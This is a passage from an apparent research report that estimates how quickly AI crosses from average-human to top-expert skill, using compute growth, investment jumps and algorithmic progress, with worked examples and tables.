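Multiplying the three rates gives about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because Epoch doesn't have all three quantities for every model. For the models where it does, the combined rate is 4.3x. Utilisation may have added another 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had figures for it. Growth in run length will be the hardest to sustain, because there is a practical limit on how long a run can last.

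Using more chips makes training more expensive. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the training costs of 41 frontier models. They counted the electricity each run used and the value its chips lost during the run, since a developer can use the chips again. By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the chips and other hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The cost of frontier runs grew 2.4x a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Using cloud rental prices instead gave 2.5x.

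Compute grew by 4.2x a year and cost by 2.4x, so operations per dollar rose by about 1.75x a year. Cottier and colleagues estimate that chips improved by only 0.14 OOMs a year, or 1.4x, but that is for arithmetic at a fixed precision. The switch to lower precision probably explains much of the difference.

Epoch AI's dashboard now puts growth in training costs at 3.5x a year and growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 1.49x a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2x, close to the dashboard's 5x for training compute. On these figures, about three quarters of the growth in OOMs comes from higher spending, so a sudden change in developers' budgets can move the growth rate off the trend.

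### The models of 2025 and 2026

The largest training run with a published estimate is Grok 4's, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is 24 times its estimate for GPT-4, which implies that training compute grew 3.9x a year.

Even this estimate is rough. Epoch AI calculated that the run took 246 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours and cost about $490 million, but it had to rely on vague public statements from xAI. At the usual 30 to 50% utilisation and standard precision, that many hours would provide only 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

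Estimates for closed models from other companies are less reliable. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and no estimate for OpenAI's o1 and o3. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inferred from benchmark scores. But elsewhere Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI spent around $200 million on the main stage of training GPT-4.5. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that would buy about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the estimate from benchmark scores.

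GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger models. Each new GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the last, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* from the AI news site Transformer. Another such increase would have taken GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

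Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for the compute. Pretraining had typically used about 100 times more compute than post-training, the later stage that refines the model. In 2024, developers made post-training much more productive, mainly by having models practise reasoning through problems. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI hadn't yet learned to apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and had little time to try because of competition.

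Outsiders can only guess how much compute was used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, though Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. If the largest runs kept growing at 4x to 5x a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026. If nobody had trained anything larger than Grok 4 by then, growth since GPT-4 would have averaged only 2.4x a year, and at that rate 2 OOMs would take more than five years.

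The faster rate is more plausible because developers have had the chips for larger runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But developers may not have used the extra capacity for a single large run.

### Which compute to count

GPT-5 shows why it matters whether the growth rate describes the largest training run or the run behind a typical leading model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, which is growth of less than 1.6x a year. The largest runs were growing at about 5x a year. The largest models weren't always the best. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

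A crossing starts when the first AI, whatever its size, reaches the level of an average human, and ends when the first AI reaches that of a top expert. If developers use the same methods at every scale, the largest training run will usually reach each level first, so the growth rate of the largest runs is the right one for a width measured at fixed algorithms. If the calculation also includes better algorithms, the compute growth and the efficiency gains must come from the same models. Combining the compute growth of the largest runs with the efficiency gains of smaller models like GPT-5 assumes that developers could already use the new methods at full scale, which Epoch AI says OpenAI couldn't do in 2025.

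Reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, makes training compute even harder to count. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI says Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this compute tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold in a year.

Rapid growth in post-training compute has little effect on total compute at first. Suppose pretraining stays at 100 units while post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months. The total goes from 101 to 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after a year. Post-training can't grow like this for long, because once it is most of the total, the whole budget has to grow about as fast. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought the pace could last little more than another year.

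The growth rate should cover the same kind of compute as the width it converts into years. Greenblatt's comparison of o1 with o3 counted reinforcement learning compute, so a width based on it needs the growth rate of reinforcement learning compute. The brain-size widths use a scaling rule for pretraining, so they need the growth rate of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's long-run trend is close to that rate, since post-training used so little compute until recently.

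The final run is also only a small part of what a developer spends on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts. Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

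Counting research compute along with the final run would make every total several times larger, but it would change the growth rate only if the final run's share of the total changed. That share probably did change at OpenAI in 2025, when research compute spending rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion while GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The final run is still the better choice for calculating a crossing time, because the widths are measured between individual trained models. Research compute mostly affects the result by producing better algorithms, which are counted separately, so including it here would count the same progress twice.

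The choice can change the time to cross 2 OOMs from months to more than a decade:

| Compute counted | Growth a year | Years to cross 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model runs since 2020 | 5x | 2.9 |
| Frontier runs of all kinds since 2018 | 4.2x | 3.2 |
| Typical leading models, 2023 to 2025 | less than 1.6x | more than 10 |
| Post-training alone, if its recent pace lasted | 1,000x | 0.7 |
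| All of OpenAI's computing capacity, 2023 to 2025 | 4.1x | 3.3 |

For a general-purpose model and a width measured at fixed algorithms, 4.5x a year remains a reasonable default, with 4x and 6x as alternatives. The 4.5x rate is well supported up to 2024, has some support up to mid-2025, and is an extrapolation after that.

### Skills without a frontier budget

These rates apply to a skill only if frontier models learn it or someone trains a specialist system with a frontier amount of compute. For most narrow skills, nobody trains such a system. When Epoch AI looked in 2025 for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, it found none for biology, audio or games, and none that only generate images. The largest language-model run on its list used 46 times that much compute.

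Cottier and colleagues estimate that the Go program AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000 to train, more than any other training run in 2017. A forecaster that year could have fitted a steep curve to the training compute of Go programs, but game-playing systems didn't keep pace with the frontier afterwards.

If a laboratory trains a specialist system on a fixed budget, its compute grows only as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI's recent figure for that is 1.49x a year, at which rate 2 OOMs take more than 11 years instead of about three. But compute for a neglected skill can also grow much faster than frontier compute. If the best system for that skill used 10²³ FLOP, a developer with a frontier budget could immediately train one with a hundred times as much.

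The right growth rate depends on who is likely to build the AI. If a general-purpose model will learn the skill in ordinary training, as language models learned translation and programming, the frontier rate applies. If the skill needs its own system, the rate has to be based on the budgets of the people building that system.

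## Dividing width by growth rate, with investment jumps

The crossing time is the width in OOMs divided by the growth rate in OOMs a year. Frontier training compute has recently grown by 4x to 5x a year, which gives these times:

| Width (OOMs) | Extra compute needed | Years at 4x a year | Years at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 10x | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 32x | 2.5 | 2.1 |
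| 2 | 100x | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1,000x | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 10,000x | 6.6 | 5.7 |

The width matters much more than the exact growth rate, because each extra OOM adds about a year and a half, while raising growth from 4x to 5x a year shortens a crossing by only 14%. Anyone who predicts a crossing in one to three years is assuming a width of about 0.6 to 2 OOMs. That fits the brain-based widths and the lower part of the range for Go, but the 4 to 5 OOMs estimated for language models in a profession would take roughly six to eight years.

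The standard example, a range 2 OOMs wide with training compute growing 4.5x a year, takes 3.1 years. Suppose the bottom of that range needs 10²⁴ FLOP and the top needs 10²⁶.

### The arithmetic of a jump

Simple division assumes that compute grows steadily, but developers sometimes raise their spending all at once. An investment jump is a one-off increase that puts a training run above the existing trend. If a jump multiplies compute by J and falls entirely inside the range, the crossing time becomes

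T = (W − log₁₀ J) / g

A tenfold jump in investment removes 1 OOM from the width and cuts the standard example from 3.1 years to 1.5. A hundredfold jump removes the whole width, so AI goes from the bottom of the range to the top in a single model generation. A doubling saves about five and a half months.

A jump in compute that falls entirely outside the range doesn't change how long the crossing takes. If compute jumps tenfold before AI reaches the bottom, AI reaches both ends 18 months sooner, but the crossing still takes 3.1 years. If a jump is partly inside the range, only that part shortens the crossing. A jump from 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP starts below the bottom of the standard example, so only about half an OOM counts and the crossing takes 2.3 years.

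A jump has to be measured against the trend, because the trend already includes rising budgets. If a developer's new model uses 100 times the compute of last year's largest model, ordinary growth accounts for a factor of 4.5 and the jump for the remaining factor of about 22. A tenfold increase over two years isn't a jump, because the trend alone would give about a 20-fold increase.

### AlphaGo and its successors

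Investment jumps are easiest in a field where nobody has spent much before, as was true of Go and most of AI in 2015. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that a separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015, starting with Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The trend line for ordinary models had reached about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by 2016. The line for the large models starts at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than a thousand times higher. The size of the jump is uncertain, and the paper's own summaries range from tenfold to a thousandfold.

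OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs of the time had cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Technology companies already owned far more chips than that for running finished models, and could use some of them for training.

AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero used even more compute. *AI and compute* reports that its training in 2017 took more than 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012. That is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 5 OOMs above the ordinary models of 2016. This jump is larger than the widest estimate for Go, which is 3 OOMs from intermediate amateur to the world's best.

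Go programs then crossed the top of the human range quickly. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and that AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Davidson puts the distance from just below professional to the best at 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs, which would take 0.8 to 2.3 years if compute grows 4.5x a year. Six months of ordinary growth covers 0.33 OOMs, and a 1.5-fold to 15-fold jump would make up the rest.

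AlphaGo's jump was probably large enough for that. But AlphaGo also used better algorithms than earlier Go programs, so the extra compute can't be the full explanation. The comparison also uses ordinary AI models as the baseline, and earlier Go programs may have used more or less compute than those.

### Reinforcement learning in reasoning models

A more recent jump occurred within the training of language models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that o3 came out only four months after o1. The tenfold figure comes from a graph OpenAI showed when it announced o3, and Epoch AI thinks the graph almost certainly shows compute for reinforcement learning alone. An early version of o1, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, scored about 25% on a hard mathematics contest, which would be very unlikely if that compute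 covered all of its training.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the increase from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. But total training compute rose much less. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, gives an example in which the tenfold jump raised the total by only 9%, which is three weeks' growth at 4.5x a year. Later tenfold steps add more:

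| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | Increase in total compute | Equivalent growth at 4.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09x | 3 weeks |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8x | 5 months |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5x | 14 months |

This jump shrinks a width measured in reinforcement learning compute by a full OOM, but one measured in total compute by only a few hundredths of an OOM. Measuring in reinforcement learning compute can therefore save a lot of time in the estimate. Ord finds that raising reinforcement learning compute by 4 OOMs took OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88% on the mathematics contest. Those 4 OOMs would take more than six years at 4.5x a year, but 16 months at the pace between o1 and o3.

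Developers have probably used up most of the room to scale reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning in its R1 model, or 20% of the compute used for pretraining. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord estimates that developers had by then raised reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by nearly a million. For a crossing that begins now, it is safer not to assume another jump that adds so little to total compute.

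Extra compute can also stop helping. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fits an S-shaped curve to performance, with a ceiling on the share of problems a model can learn to solve with a given training method. If that ceiling is below the level of a top expert, no jump in investment will get the model to that level without a better method.

### How large a jump could be

In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates how much bigger a single training run could become if a developer used a larger share of the world's chips. He starts from an estimate that all the world's chips in 2022, running non-stop for a year, could do between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. He thinks one run could realistically use a tenth of that, for example by taking 30% of the chips for four months. The largest known run at the time used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run could grow by 3 to 4 OOMs.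 He warns that the chip figures could easily be wrong by an OOM.

Developers have since used much of that room. Using only the chips that existed in 2022, a developer could train a model with 0.6 to 1.6 OOMs more compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known run. The world now has more and better chips, so a larger jump is possible, but a hundredfold jump would still take a very large share of them.

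Davidson expects spending to rise quickly after "wake up", his term for the point when governments and large companies recognise how much advanced AI could be worth. His best guess is that the largest training run's share of the world's computing power would then grow by one OOM every two years, though he can imagine it growing by 2 OOMs in one year or by only 1 OOM in four years.

His best guess for the investment jump is close to the existing trend. He expects the world's supply of chips to grow by another 0.1 OOMs a year, so spending on the largest run would grow by about 0.6 OOMs a year in total. It has recently grown by 3.5x, or 0.54 OOMs, a year. His final calculation uses a slower rate for the largest run's share of chips, about an OOM every three years. On these numbers, only the fast end of his range is a real investment jump.

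That fast case might involve one company buying most of a year's output from Nvidia, which designs AI chips, or TSMC, which manufactures them, to train a model with a hundred times the previous record for compute. Ord says xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. A run a hundred times larger, using the same chips for the same length of time, would need 20 million. Grok 4's run cost about $490 million, so the larger run would cost about $49 billion at the same price per operation. OpenAI's entire research compute budget for 2025 was about $9 billion. A tenfold jump, at about $5 billion, is much easier to imagine. For a skill that developers have neglected, even a hundredfold jump might cost only a few million dollars.

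### Growth after the jump

A jump saves the full amount of time only if compute keeps growing at the old rate from its new, higher level. Suppose compute jumps tenfold at the start of the standard example, and the developer then can't afford a larger run until the old trend has caught up. Compute stays flat for a year and a half, and AI reaches top-expert level after 3.1 years, the same as without the jump. A hundredfold jump avoids this problem because AI is already at top-expert level when growth stalls.

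Sevilla and colleagues found signs of slower growth after AlphaGo. Compute for the large models doubled about every ten months, which is growth of 2.3x a year, compared with about every six months for ordinary models. If growth in the standard example slowed to 2.3x a year after a tenfold jump, the remaining OOM would take 2.8 years, and the jump would save less than four months. However, they had only 16 large models and say the slowdown might be noise. They found no slowdown when they looked only at record-setting models.

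Jumps also distort growth rates. *AI and compute* fitted a line to the years 2012 to 2018 and found that compute grew by about 10x a year. Sevilla and colleagues cite a later analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found that compute took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. Compute would take two years to grow by 2 OOMs at the first rate and more than 13 years at the second. Sevilla and colleagues think both analyses erred by fitting a single trend to models from two groups, so the jump to the larger group looked like rapid growth and the period after it looked like stagnation. A forecaster who uses a growth rate fitted across a jump and also subtracts that jump from the width counts it twice.

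The data don't clearly show whether compute at the frontier has ever jumped off its trend. Epoch AI found that a trend with a sudden break fits the largest models better than a single steady trend, whether or not the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. But without those two programs, a slowdown in growth around 2018 fits slightly better than a break, so a calculation without a jump is a reasonable default for a general-purpose model.

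### Gaps between releases

The formula assumes that compute grows continuously, but developers release models months or years apart. Take a skill that needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP at the bottom of the range and 10²⁵ at the top. Its width is 1.3 OOMs, so the predicted crossing time is two years. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the range, and GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. To someone who tested only those two models, AI would seem to have crossed the whole range at once in March 2023. Testing more developers' models would help, since Google's PaLM, released in 2022, used 2 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been inside the range.

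The effect is strongest for narrow ranges. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, a developer that uses 100 times more compute for each new model, as OpenAI did up to GPT-4, releases one every 3.1 years. If a range is 0.5 OOMs wide and could start anywhere between two releases, there is a 75% chance that the developer skips it. There is a 25% chance that a model lands inside it, and then the crossing appears to take 3.1 years, until the next release. The average is 0.8 years, as the formula predicts, but any single crossing would appear to take either no time or 3.1 years.

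A narrow range that AI seems to cross instantly is therefore weak evidence of an investment jump.

### Combining the uncertainties

Because T is a ratio, errors in the width and the growth rate multiply. If the width is anywhere from 1 to 4 OOMs and the growth rate is anywhere from 4x to 6x a year, the crossing takes between 1.3 years (smallest width, fastest growth) and 6.6 years (largest width, slowest growth).

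Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together, so this overstates the uncertainty a little if the errors are independent. Let s be half the distance between the natural logarithms of the low and high values. Independent errors then combine as

s_T = √(s_W² + s_g²)

The width has an s of 0.69 and the growth rate has an s of 0.13. The combined s is 0.70, only slightly more than the width's alone, so better data on compute growth would barely improve the forecast. The range narrows to between 1.4 and 5.9 years.

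Errors in the width and the growth rate can be correlated. A forecaster might estimate both by comparing an old model with a new one. If the compute estimate for the new model is too high, both numbers come out too large, and part of the error cancels in the division.

A simple set of low, middle and high cases shows how much an investment jump matters for each width:

| Case | Width (OOMs) | Growth a year | Years with no jump | Years with a tenfold jump | Years with a hundredfold jump |
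|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 6x | 1.3 | one model generation | one model generation |
| Middle | 2 | 4.5x | 3.1 | 1.5 | one model generation |
| High | 4 | 4x | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, contain a similar calculation for a much broader range, from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. His low case is 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year, which takes six months. His high case is 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year, which takes 16 years. The width varies by a factor of 8 and the growth rate by a factor of 4, so the times differ by a factor of 32.

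His middle case is a width of 3.5 OOMs and growth of 1.3 OOMs a year, which gives about three years. That is close to the 3.1 years of the standard example, although the width is almost twice as large. The growth rate is also twice as high, because he measures effective compute, and better algorithms supply 0.8 of the 1.3 OOMs a year.

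## Adding algorithmic progress

Dividing a width by the growth in training compute gives the crossing time, assuming algorithms don't improve. In the standard example, developers would need 3.1 years to make their training runs a hundred times larger. In practice, they also find better methods every year, so the compute needed to reach a given level falls. Algorithmic progress is how fast it falls per year. At 3x a year, a level that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after.

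Suppose algorithms improve 3x a year in the standard example, where reaching the top of the range takes 10²⁶ FLOP with the algorithms available at the start. After a year, the largest run has grown from 10²⁴ to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reaching the top takes only 3.3 × 10²⁵, so the gap has shrunk from 100x to about 7x. The largest run reaches the top after 1.8 years, using about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh of the amount needed with the original algorithms.

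Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, makes this easier to calculate. Its growth in OOMs a year is compute growth, g, plus algorithmic progress, a, so

T = W / (g + a)

Algorithmic progress of 3x a year adds 0.48 OOMs a year to the 0.65 from compute, so the crossing takes 2 / (0.65 + 0.48) = 1.8 years. At 6x a year (0.78 OOMs), it takes 1.4 years. The OOMs add because the yearly factors multiply, so 4.5x growth in compute and 3x algorithmic progress together make 13.5x a year.

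With algorithmic progress, an investment jump removes the same number of OOMs from the width but saves less time. In the standard example, a tenfold jump saves 1.5 years if algorithms don't improve and 0.9 years if they improve 3x a year.

Recent reports give similar combined rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 3 to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10x a year. At that rate, 2 OOMs take two years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts compute growth at about 5x a year and algorithmic progress at 2x to 6x. Multiplying these gives 10x to 30x a year, so 2 OOMs take 1.4 to 2 years.

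### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers mostly measure algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years and working out how much of the improvement didn't come from extra compute. Training old kinds of model with today's budgets would be more direct, but hardly anyone does this at full scale.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues did this with 230 language models. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its size, amount of training data and date. The compute needed for a given performance fell by about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023, or 22,000-fold in total. The 3x rate is the usual figure for historical progress, and it covers only pretraining.

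The formula assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any one time. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most compute, the formula attributes some of the effect of their algorithms to compute, and its estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less compute than others, the estimate is too high. Ho discusses this problem in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and accepts a critic's point that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that one developer can need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. It attributes a gain of only 7.5x to shared algorithmic improvements, compared with growth of nearly 5,000x in compute at the frontier.

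Ho and colleagues tried to separate compute from algorithms by using the slope they had found within the LLaMA families, k = 0.168. They subtracted the contribution of compute from each frontier model's score and found that the remainder, b, rose by 0.297 units a year. The fall in compute needed is then

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6x a year

The result depends heavily on k, because the less capability compute adds, the more of the improvement algorithms must account for. The first two LLaMA families give estimates of 5x and 4x a year, but LLaMA 3.1 has a flatter slope and gives 20x. Across the three families, the estimates run from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out.

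Other estimates that seem to agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar ones: the historical 3x a year, a guess of about 4x from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and another 3x from a study of prices. The price study uses what developers charge to run open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it is weak evidence of the compute needed to train a better model.

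Ho's own best guess is now about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This is higher than the historical figure partly because it includes gains from post-training, such as the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models. But he finds such a fast rate hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so 10x a year would make its methods about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the gain came from better training data, which "algorithmic progress" usually includes.

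### Reaching an old level and reaching a new one

The fastest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the least compute any model had used to reach that score and tracked how it fell from 2023 to 2025. The median fall was 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the scores he trusted most was about 60x. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x. Taking other evidence into account, he expects a fall of about 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

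Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44x but the median stayed at 16x, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thinks the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. But he agreed that 3x was too low for this kind of progress, and he forecast a 13-fold fall in a year for one score.

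Scher measured what he calls "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls after some AI has already reached it. A crossing ends when the first AI reaches the top. If that AI takes 10²⁶ FLOP and another developer matches it a year later with 5 × 10²⁴, the second model has no effect on the crossing time. The relevant measure for crossing time is how much algorithmic progress raises the best performance available at the largest scale.

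Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires an existing larger model, so it can't produce the first AI at a new level. Catch-up can also be faster because later developers know that the level is achievable and may know roughly how the first developer reached it. Scher points out that frontier progress could still be very valuable if extra compute on its own brings sharply diminishing returns.

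The high figures are useful for other questions. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about whether governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of 3x to 60x a year. It examines when dangerous models might need so little compute that they could be trained on small, unmonitored clusters, and the catch-up rate is the right one for that question.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly separates efficiency from capability in a model of AI research. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of tasks AI can perform at all. More copies of a weak AI may not replace a strong one, just as any number of first-year computer science students might fail to match an outstanding researcher. Using less compute for work at the average human level therefore doesn't move an AI towards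 top-expert level unless the same improvements also make a better model possible.

### Whether software multiplies compute or changes its exponent

The formula for T assumes that an algorithmic improvement multiplies compute by the same amount at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by looking for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold historical gain. They compared modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, which transformers replaced.

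They first trained small models with individual components swapped for older ones. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2x. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs, improved it by only 7.9x, although multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7x.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance threshold and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 models gave an early transformer a 352x advantage. Better balancing of model size and training data added 3.7x and the smaller changes 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first two gains both grow with scale and make up 88% of the total in OOMs.

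On this account, much of the measured progress came from using more compute with a few good designs, and only part from new inventions each year. The rate also depends on which design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing transformers that use a later design called mixture of experts. The efficiency advantage of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. The evidence is limited, because the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five OOMs below the 2023 comparison at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

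A reviewer of Davidson's takeoff model had made a similar objection in mathematical terms. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argues that software should be an exponent on hardware instead of multiplying it. The main evidence is a comparison of LSTMs and transformers on speech data, where the avoidable part of the error fell as compute to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. The two designs performed equally well at C₀ = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Above that point, an LSTM matches a transformer only if

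C(LSTM) / C₀ = (C(transformer) / C₀)^1.18

The exponent is 0.197 divided by 0.167. The transformer's advantage is about 10x at 10²⁴ FLOP and 22x at 10²⁶. The reviewer calculates that going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would multiply the advantage by about 150, which a fixed multiplier would miss. With three such changes in design, the error would be a factor of several million.

A constant multiplier lowers the compute needed at both ends of the crossing by the same factor, so such an improvement doesn't change the width if it arrives before the crossing starts. A higher exponent reduces the width. If the standard example's 2 OOMs describe the old design, a design with an exponent 1.18 times as large needs only 2 / 1.18 = 1.7 OOMs. With compute growing 4.5x a year, the crossing then takes 2.6 years, even without further algorithmic improvements.

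If the exponent is itself rising, the two growth rates no longer simply add. Let x be the number of OOMs by which training compute exceeds C₀, and p the exponent relative to the old design. Effective compute is then p × x OOMs above C₀, and it grows each year by

p × g + x × (yearly change in p)

The second term increases with x, so the same change in exponent is worth more to a developer with a larger training run.

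The evidence so far suggests that changes in exponent are rare. Gundlach and colleagues found one between LSTMs and transformers, but almost none between a transformer with 2017-style components and a modern one. The reviewer thought the field might produce an advance as large as the move from LSTMs to transformers every five to ten years. A multiplier is therefore a reasonable approximation for a crossing that takes a few years and has transformers at both ends. It should measure progress relative to recent transformers, because a width measured on transformers already includes their advantage over LSTMs. Gundlach's later analysis, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at fixed data and model size at about 1.6x a year. That excludes better data, so it probably understates total algorithmic progress.

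### Counting the same gain twice

A width taken from successive released models can already include algorithmic progress. In the standard example with progress of 3x a year, the first AI at the top uses 14 times the compute of the first AI at the bottom, or 1.16 OOMs more. A forecaster who looked up those two models might conclude that the skill is 1.16 OOMs wide. Dividing that by the growth in effective compute, 1.13 OOMs a year, gives 1.0 years. The correct answer is 1.8 years. The forecaster's estimate is too low because it counts algorithmic progress twice, first in the smaller compute gap and again in the growth rate.

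A forecaster can check for this by asking whether the two models used the same training recipe. If they did, the compute ratio is a width at fixed algorithms, and the growth rate should include algorithmic progress. If the recipes differ, the forecaster should add the algorithmic gain between them back to the width. The models above are 1.8 years apart, so the gain is 1.8 × 0.48, or about 0.84 OOMs, and the corrected width is 2 OOMs. Dividing the uncorrected 1.16 OOMs by compute growth alone also gives 1.8 years, but that is just the time between the two models, which the forecaster already knew.

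Most of the widths in this report pass the check. Davidson's range for Go comes from a single program. His comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 and Greenblatt's comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 both allow for better algorithms. Greenblatt's comparison of o1 with o3 is less clear, because he uses OpenAI's tenfold increase in compute and notes that better algorithms and data may also have contributed. If they did, the true width is larger than he estimates.

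A forecaster also has to use the same rate of algorithmic progress to correct a width and to convert it into years. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, or 2.7 OOMs at their average slope. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, which at the same slope is 1.42 OOMs of effective compute, and 2.7 / 1.42 = 1.9 years. With the flatter LLaMA 3.1 slope, the gap becomes 3.8 OOMs and the growth rate about 2.0 OOMs a year, which still gives 1.9 years. The slope cancels out because the calculation is just 1.05 units divided by 0.55 units a year. But a forecaster who combined the 2.7 OOM width from the average slope with the 20x rate from LLaMA 3.1 would get 1.4 years.

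The same figures give a rough check on compute growth. Algorithms contributed about 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year, leaving 0.25 for compute. At the average slope, that corresponds to compute growth of 4.5x a year, the same as in the standard example.

### Crossing times with algorithms included

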